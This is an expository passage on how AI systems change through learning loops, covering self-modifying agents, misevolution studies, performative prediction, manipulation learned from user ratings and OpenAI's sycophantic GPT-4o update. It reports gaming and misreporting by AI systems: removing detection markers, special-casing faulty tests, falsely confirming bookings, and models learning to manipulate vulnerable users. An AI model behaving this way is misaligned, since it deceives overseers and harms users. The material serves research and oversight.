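The process starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. It reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, suggests an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent first attempts ten tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins all its predecessors in an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. For the next round, the system picks an agent from the archive at random, favoring those that score well and have had few offspring. A weak agent can therefore lead to a strong one later, as happened twice in the line that produced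 the best agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The new agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, and could try a problem several times and have another model choose the best attempt. The improvements also worked with a different model. When the researchers switched both agents from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% and the best agent 59.5%.

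The results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, also show why a score used to select agents needs an independent check. On the small sample of tasks used during the search, the success rate rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. A system that picks the best of many agents on a small sample tends to pick one that was partly lucky.

The system also engaged in reward hacking, by editing code instead of weights. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the research, used the system to reduce cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have done something, such as run software tests. According to The Decoder, the system developed ways to detect such claims, but in some cases it removed the markers that the detection relied on, which improved the score without solving the problem.

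Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive records every change and the agent it came from. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. One run took about two weeks. They did not use the agents for real software development, and the feedback came from benchmarks, so the experiment is not a learning loop in the sense used here. A company could make it one by replacing the benchmarks with results from its customers.

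### When an agent can alter its learning rule

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code that they used to solve tasks and to modify themselves, so they could get better at proposing changes. The rules for scoring agents, keeping them in the archive and choosing the next parent stayed fixed.

Some systems can also change the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two such research systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a hypothetical AI that could rewrite any of its code, including the code responsible for learning, once it had proved mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents.

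This case differs from the others because a single change can affect how the agent judges all later ones. With a fixed learning rule *U*, experience *e* changes the agent from *s*ₙ to

*s*ₙ₊₁ = *U*(*s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

If the agent can alter the rule, each step produces both a new agent and a new rule:

(*s*ₙ₊₁, *U*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Suppose the server agent may save a script only if the script passes 100 tests, including 20 slow ones that check for security flaws. If the agent can edit the tests, it might drop the slow ones to learn faster. No script has changed yet, so someone who looks only at the scripts will see nothing wrong. But the agent will save every later script without a security check, and restoring the tests would not remove the scripts it had already saved.

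A new learning rule is also harder to test than a new tool. A developer can run the tool on some tasks and look at the results. To test a learning rule, the developer has to let the agent learn under it for many rounds, and some effects may appear only later. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by assuming that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving its own code. Their results give this some support, since progress soon slowed when the first agent made all the modifications. The assumption is less plausible for an agent whose main task doesn't involve editing software.

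An agent can change how it learns without access to its code. If a support assistant saves the note "only keep lessons from chats that ended within five minutes", that note changes what it learns from then on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes using task results to improve how an agent organizes its memory, which would make such changes a normal part of its operation. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. For this to work in the support assistant, the protected part would have to control the rules for saving notes as well as the code.

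### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how learning can make agents less safe even when nobody attacks them. They call this misevolution and tested changes to memory, workflows, tools and weights.

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these strategies in its prompt. In the workflow experiment, the program AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the steps an agent used for simple coding tasks. The researchers gave the same kind of harmful requests to the original and improved agents, then tried adding a warning to the prompt.

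| What changed | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, a warning telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The experiment compared an agent that had a set of strategies in its prompt with one that had none, so it doesn't show whether refusals fell because of particular lessons or because the prompt had a lot of added text about solving coding problems. The harm to users would be the same either way, but the remedy might differ.

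The drop in refusals in the workflow experiment has a simpler explanation, which is that the improved workflow made three attempts at each request and picked one. The original agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests. If each of the three attempts independently had that chance of refusal and the workflow always picked an answer over a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. The actual figure was 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that the selection step caused most of the drop. In one example, that step picked working malware over a harmless simulation because the working version was more detailed.

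In a second memory experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models short histories of past cases and how people had rated the results. They wrote 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated an action that had earned good ratings but was wrong for the new case. A medical agent whose past patients had liked reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Without the histories, no model made an unsafe choice. Because the researchers designed the cases to make the past ratings misleading, the results show that models can make this mistake, but not how often they would make it in use.

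They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a company that reviewed it after round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

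Shao and colleagues tested how agents reuse their own tools by giving them pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks a compressed file. In the second, reusing that tool could be dangerous, because the file might contain instructions to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models and 25 pairs, the agents acted unsafely 65.5% of the time. An agent that wrote new code for every task might make many of the same mistakes, but a mistake in a saved tool can recur in many later tasks.

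Agents were even worse at judging software from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects, and the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time to turn these copies into tools. When the prompt told the model to check for safety first, the refusal rate rose to 69%. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, an automatic scan for flaws before the agent saves a tool and another check when it reuses the tool.

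The experiments that updated model weights used tasks the models had made up rather than data from real use. Safety declined in all the models, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. A computer-use agent lost its tendency to avoid phishing websites. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which did not fully restore its safety.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle their memories more carefully. The training results from CLaaS also suggest that safety need not decline. The model followed its safety-related instructions much more often after learning, because the reward measured whether it did. By contrast, the agents that Shao and colleagues tested were learning to finish tasks or please users, and were not rewarded for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

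### How visible and reversible the changes are

Tallam compares the parts of an agent that can change by how often they change (μ), how strongly they affect behavior (*c*), how easily a person can undo a change (*r*) and how easily a person can see it (*o*), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The difficulty of governing a part is then

*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*)/(*o* + 0.05)

The values in the table are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements.

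| Part of the agent | μ | *c* | *r* | *o* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description changes most often but is the easiest to govern because a person can read it and change it back. Memory is only partly visible because a reviewer can read every note and still not know how much each one affects the agent's decisions. Weights are the hardest to inspect, but their low reversibility score, *r*, depends on the system. An operator who has kept an old checkpoint, or who can remove an adapter as in CLaaS, can undo a weight change completely but loses everything the model has learned since. If *r* were 0.90 instead of 0.10, the difficulty score for weights would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, well below the score for memory.

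Tallam's list has no separate entry for tools or the agent's own code. Both are as readable as a self-description, but flaws in a program are easy to miss. Deleting a bad tool does not repair the files it damaged. Online Experiential Learning deliberately turns a readable list of lessons into weights, which makes changes less visible.

Tallam's second experiment weakens the evidence from the first that memory makes changes to an agent hard to undo. In the first, restoring an agent's self-description but not its memories left much of the change in place. The second used two other models and gave them 50 general technical questions and answers as memories. Agents with these memories and the restored self-description gave answers that differed from the original agent's about as much as the answers of an agent with the changed self-description and no memories. Tallam notes that any extra text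 in the prompt might have had this effect, so the experiment does not establish that the memories preserved the earlier change.

### Which of these are in products, and who can review them

Memory is the only one of these mechanisms that is common in consumer products. ChatGPT saves short notes about each user, who can view and delete them in the settings. In April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past chats more generally. Users could switch this feature off but could not edit it note by note. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes about each project in text files on the programmer's computer, and OpenClaw also stores its memory in files that its user can open and change. Spark offers companies a memory that many agents share.

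Automatic changes to weights are much rarer in products. Cursor trains Composer on real use, but Online Experiential Learning, OpenClaw-RL and CLaaS are research systems whose published tests used games, simulated users and simulated attacks. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the agents that can edit their own learning rules are also research systems.

When an agent keeps notes for one person, the user, rather than the developer, has the chance to review them. A programmer can read Claude Code's notes at any time, but the agent may use a new note before anyone has reviewed it. The programmer may also misjudge some notes. A note to "skip the slow tests" might seem convenient until a bug gets through.

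When a company runs the agent, its staff can inspect the memory, but its customers usually cannot. In a shared system such as Spark, a lesson from one customer's conversation can affect the next customer, even if they deal with different agents. The first customer may have given the feedback without knowing the agent would learn from it, and the second cannot see the lesson or object to it.

Someone who runs OpenClaw-RL at home may have nobody to review the model's changes. The developer who released the original weights cannot see how they have changed. The user can see each reply and complain about it, but cannot interpret the new weights and probably has no tests to run on them. The user can still restore the original model if they notice that something has gone wrong.

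## Behavior that loops learn although nobody chose it

Suppose a news site retrains a recommender every night and scores it on how well it predicts which articles readers will click. The score can rise in three ways. The recommender can get better at recognizing what readers already like, as the site intends. It can exploit flaws in the scoring, as Composer did when it avoided penalties by making broken tool calls. Or it can change the readers. If people who follow only celebrity news are the easiest to predict, the score rises when other readers start doing the same or stop visiting.

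A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot gain by changing people, because last year's clicks stay the same whatever it predicts. In a learning loop, each model affects what people read next, and therefore the data for the next model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that the algorithm itself causes in the data. Such a shift can be desirable. For example, a collision warning is meant to make the driver brake, which makes its prediction false.

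### Retraining on data that the model helped to produce

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of this feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a model with weights θ is in use, and let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on an example *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

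PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining takes only the predictions into account. It collects data under the current model, θₜ, and picks the new weights that fit this data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

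Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formulas work for the news site. Suppose it has two equally large groups of readers. At normal prominence, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would click on a sports story. The site displays the story more prominently to readers with a higher predicted click rate, so each percentage point above 50% in the prediction adds 0.3 points to the actual click rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.3. The table shows group A (group B is its mirror image).

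| Model in use | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Third | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Fourth | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Stable point | 64.3% | 64.3% |

If θ is the distance between the prediction and 50%, retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, where μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. Each round of retraining removes 70% of the remaining gap between θ and that point.

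The general condition for convergence is ε < γ/β. ε limits how far a given change in the weights can move the data, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. When the condition holds, there is a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. In the example, β equals γ, so this factor is 0.3.

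If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, and every driver who sees the prediction takes another route. The bridge empties, so the retrained model predicts no jam, and all the drivers return. Each new model fits the previous day's traffic but mispredicts the traffic on the day it is used. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can also fail to converge if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, even when people react only slightly.

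The curvature condition is a problem for neural networks because their loss usually has many dips and flat regions as the weights vary. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by redefining D in terms of the model's predictions instead of its weights. Other researchers have changed the retraining procedure. One method in the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) penalizes large changes between one model and the next.

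The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when it is used. But readers remember what they have read, so if a site returns to its January model in June, readers may not react as they did in January.

### Why a stable point can be a bad one

A model can be at a stable point because it has made its own predictions come true. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank considers a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's data then confirms the prediction, so retraining doesn't change the model, even though a lower rate might have prevented the default.

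A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk. At the news site, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.2296. A model that predicted a 75% click rate for group A would have a lower error, 0.2250, even though only 67.5% of the group would click. The higher prediction leads to a more prominent display, which makes readers' behavior more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Neither error measures whether group A benefits from seeing more sports.

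Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. When people react more strongly, retraining can converge to the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where this happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Suppose a music service gives a new genre an amount of space *s*, and listeners' interest settles at 0.8*s* because people come to like what they hear. The service's profit is interest times space, minus a cost of *s*²/2. At *s* = 1, interest is 0.8 and profit is 0.3. If interest stayed at 0.8, the most profitable amount of space would be 0.8, with a profit of 0.32. But when the service makes that change, interest falls to 0.64 and profit to 0.192. The next retraining cuts the space to 0.64, and with further retraining both the space and the profit shrink toward zero.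 Each update looked like an improvement when judged on the data available at the time, so an automatic gate that tested new models on recent data would have accepted them all.

### Why the choice of learning algorithm matters

In the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues study, each round takes the latest data as given, so the retraining changes people only as a side effect. Some other learning algorithms favor models that change people in ways that raise the score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive were absent, and revealed if the algorithm can learn to follow it. They built small tests to find which algorithms reveal the incentive to shift the data.

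In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers makes the other easier to predict at the next step. The program fails if it makes a worse prediction to make a later one easier.

Another test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

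| Previous action | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward at the current step and 1 less at the next. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because it means giving up reward now to improve the agent's later situation. A recommender would do something similar if it showed readers a less suitable article today because the article made them easier to predict tomorrow.

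Agents given ordinary training almost always passed both tests, but they often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations. This common method trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best and randomly varies their training settings. When the method compares the agents, one that always cooperates has a reward of 0 and one that always defects has −0.5, so the method copies the cooperator. This extra selection changed what the agents learned, even though the reward was the same as before and each agent still trained only on its current reward.

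Agents sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so the problem can appear without a longer view. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, so cooperation coincides with high rewards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed for a similar reason without a population or selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

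A company could add this kind of selection to a learning loop without noticing. Suppose it trains ten checkpoints on immediate clicks, gives each its own group of users for a month, and keeps the one that performs best in the final week. A checkpoint that made its users more predictable in the first three weeks would have an advantage.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change the first one makes. The company would do this by regularly moving users from one checkpoint to another. In the small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its normal level. With only ten learners and selection at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

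Swapping did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, in which seeing an article on a topic increased a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Recommenders trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below 60%.

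Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they programmed the simulated readers to change in these ways, but argue that the learning algorithm can increase the change. Their 2020 results came from very small models, so they do not show how large the effect would be on a real news site.

### Singling out users who can be manipulated

A language model can change what it tells each user, so it can learn different behavior for people who react differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training used these ratings, and the updated model then held the next conversations. The experiments used four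 settings, which covered about 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky action | A user who took the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks so that more users took the action |
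| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The false booking confirmation exploits the measurement, since the user cannot see that the booking failed when giving feedback. The advice setting is a small case of changing the user, in which the model got better ratings later in the conversation by influencing what the person did. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

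Not every user would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixed population of simulated users. Most disliked encouragement to do harm. The rest, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

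A small minority of users is enough for a model to learn this behavior. If a reply scores 1 when the user likes it and 0 otherwise, giving everyone good advice scores 0.98 on average, and encouraging everyone scores 0.02. Encouraging only the 2% who like it, and giving everyone else good advice, scores 1. The other 98% never see the encouragement, so their feedback doesn't discourage it. The model needs only some clue to which users are which, and users did not have to be explicitly described as gullible.

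This pattern is also hard to detect. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When 2% of users were manipulable, the scores did not differ. The model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either, since it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

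Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the models were safer than they were. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the conversations about personal problems, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

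Training also increased harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. All these models date from 2024, and the experiments rewarded only one or two turns of conversation. In trials with up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The study therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to change a person over weeks or months.

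### Whether real users give this kind of feedback

The main objection to these experiments is that the simulated users gave extreme feedback. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic, because users who took the risky action always had a good experience. They respond that the result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. A user might do so because the harm comes later, because they can't see part of the chatbot's work, or because they want to corrupt the model.

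Later evidence from a real product supports the reply on this point. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as ones where Claude confirmed a persecution story or wrote every message in someone's romantic relationship. The most common severe risk, to users' beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

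Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, but a rating given when Claude wrote the message could not reflect that regret. Most people who acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed still held the belief, so even a later rating might have been positive. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for distortion.

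These findings show that real users sometimes give good ratings to replies that may harm them, but not that Claude learned the behavior from such ratings or that it targets anyone. The classifiers make mistakes, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Some users may also knowingly prefer to hand over a decision.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions used feedback from real users. Its reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues had little success filtering out this bias, and safety scores fell in both versions of the model trained on hearts. The clearest fault was that the model added unnecessary goodbyes, which raised its reward score without improving its responses. The researchers did not test whether the users themselves had changed or whether the model treated vulnerable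 people differently.

Some evidence suggests that users change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined users' messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. The range of concepts in these messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. This is consistent with a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and make them more uniform. But a new release can also attract different users or be useful for different tasks, and either could narrow the range of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs.

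A few hostile users can also affect everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that users who could only rate a model's replies could spread false information through later versions of the model with a small amount of malicious feedback. The attackers intended this result, but the developer and other users did not.

### Tests on newer models

Two more recent studies test parts of the same mechanism. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. The trained models were more successful, but also more deceptive.

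| Task | Gain in success | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Engaging an audience | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These problems appeared even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were again simulated, and a simulated customer loses nothing by buying a bad product. The percentages are also relative increases, so disinformation could nearly triple and still be uncommon.

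*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models, some of them from 2026, without training any of them. The researchers first recorded which of two options a model recommended to a customer, then told it to promote the other one. In one conversation, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until it was told to promote the voucher. It then cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

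Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to promote, and 12 used a customer's distress or money problems to do so. Among the nine open models, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money problems than when they said money was no issue. Distress raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they were knowledgeable. GPT-6.1-sol followed the instruction in at most 2.1% of its replies.

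This study partly resolves the doubt about older models. Many newer models can already recognize a vulnerability and use it, so a learning loop would only have to reward the behavior. But these models were following a hidden instruction from a business rather than discovering the tactic through feedback. GPT-6.1-sol's resistance is encouraging, although Jiang and colleagues did not test whether it would survive training on user ratings.

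They also tested whether software could detect the exploitation from the conversation alone. Detectors trained for the task were right 79% of the time. General language models acting as judges averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. A learning loop might find one of these, so a filter based on known cases gives limited protection.

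### Reward hacking without any change to the weights

Some of these effects can occur even when a model's weights stay fixed. A model can receive feedback in its prompt, revise its work and receive more feedback. If the feedback is vague or faulty, the model can exploit it and move further from what its developer intended with each round. *COBALT* (2026) calls this in-context reward hacking and cites earlier work on it by McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) and Pan and colleagues (2024).

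*COBALT* examines this in coding tasks by giving models incorrect test results. Suppose a model has written a correct function that returns the larger of two numbers, but a faulty test expects 2 when the inputs are 2 and 5. The model might add a special case that returns 2 for those inputs, which makes the program pass the test but give the wrong answer. Even the latest models in the study often made changes like this. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the behavior, but a considerable amount remained.

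A wrong test in a benchmark is artificial, and a programmer may notice the special case. In ordinary software work, though, tests are often incomplete, and an agent may revise its code many times before anyone looks at it. The models in this experiment could change only their own code, so they exploited the measurement without affecting any user. An agent that writes social media posts could exploit the measurement and affect users too. If its prompt includes the number of likes for each earlier post, it may write angrier posts because those got more likes, and the posts may attract followers who prefer anger. The next set of likes would then favor anger even more.

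Starting a new conversation removes the feedback from the prompt, but it does not bring back the followers who left. An agent that has saved what it learned, like the one that came to rely on refunds for good ratings, also carries the feedback into the new conversation.

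## Where developers keep or remove human review

A developer can have people review each change before release to try to catch faults a model has learned. OpenAI did this with its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o and still released a model that flattered users.

### A launch decision that followed the metrics

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

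As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. The new ratings reward gives the flattering reply a 0.15 advantage, and a second change gives it another 0.10. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05, so training makes flattery more common.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behavior, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, and some felt its behavior was slightly off. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It launched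 because of the positive signals from users, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account in The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful for A/B testing. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users too much. Three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

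OpenAI says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The newspaper describes a much clearer warning, but both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged its A/B tests by the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded. A good result was evidence that training had raised the reward, but not that the reward was a good one. OpenAI then chose the users' favorite from several candidates, which selected further for high ratings.

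People had evidence against HH and could have stopped it, so this was not a closed loop. But they followed the metric, and a script that launched the version with the best results would have launched the same one. They did not use the advantage of having people decide, which was that they could act on a concern that no test had measured.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to return to GG, its version from late March, although GG was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

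Users' ratings therefore helped HH win, but their written complaints helped to remove it. The people who complained may not have been typical, but they could explain what was wrong, which they could not have done with a thumbs-down.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence was only a tester's judgment and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

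In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up ratings. How much the plan helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH would have scored well if the measure was whether people came back.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), co-written by former chief technologists of two US consumer-protection agencies, criticized the lack of outside checks. Three months after the rollback, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification of them. The brief also asked who had authorized the release and what score an update needed to pass. Sycophancy tests were already available, including one Anthropic developed in 2022 and others published by researchers.

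GPT‑5, which became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT‑4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found the new model cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The pressure that had favored HH remained, though the company now had more reason to resist it.

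Releases have also become faster. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models at a much faster cadence and that release cycles had "come down greatly". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It had strengthened these requirements after agents broke into another company's systems, which is a very different problem from flattery. These sources don't show whether OpenAI would now stop an update like HH because a tester felt vaguely uneasy about it.

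### Five pipelines compared

The table compares ChatGPT's updates with four systems from earlier sections.

| System | Who defines the signal | Who accepts a change | Length of a cycle | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Cursor, using programmers' reactions | Undisclosed | 1.5–2 hours | Cursor (procedure undisclosed) |
| Composer, 2026 | Cursor, using programmers' reactions | Test suites, and possibly a person (undisclosed) | About 5 hours | Cursor (procedure undisclosed) |
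| ChatGPT's GPT‑4o updates, to May 2025 | OpenAI, partly using users' ratings | OpenAI's staff | About 10 weeks on average | OpenAI, in about 24 hours |
| Lyft's matching algorithm | Lyft | Software, after staff approved the algorithm as a whole | Continuous, as rides happen | Lyft (procedure undisclosed) |
| Agent memory, as in Claude Code | The agent, within its developer's instructions | The agent | During a task or between tasks | The user, by deleting a note |

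In the first four systems, the company decides what counts as success, and users or drivers supply only the data. The companies disclose much less about how they accept or undo each change. Lyft, for example, could return to its old algorithm during its switchback tests, but has not described how it would undo a week of bad updates while keeping the new algorithm.

Agent memory gives users the most control over a change once it has been made, though the least beforehand. A programmer can delete a bad note from Claude Code's memory in seconds, whereas a ChatGPT user in April 2025 could not restore the March version.

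### How much review a fast loop would need

A release every five hours comes to at most about 1,750 a year, and Cursor Tab's 12 to 16 updates a day would come to between 4,400 and 5,800 a year. By comparison, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year.

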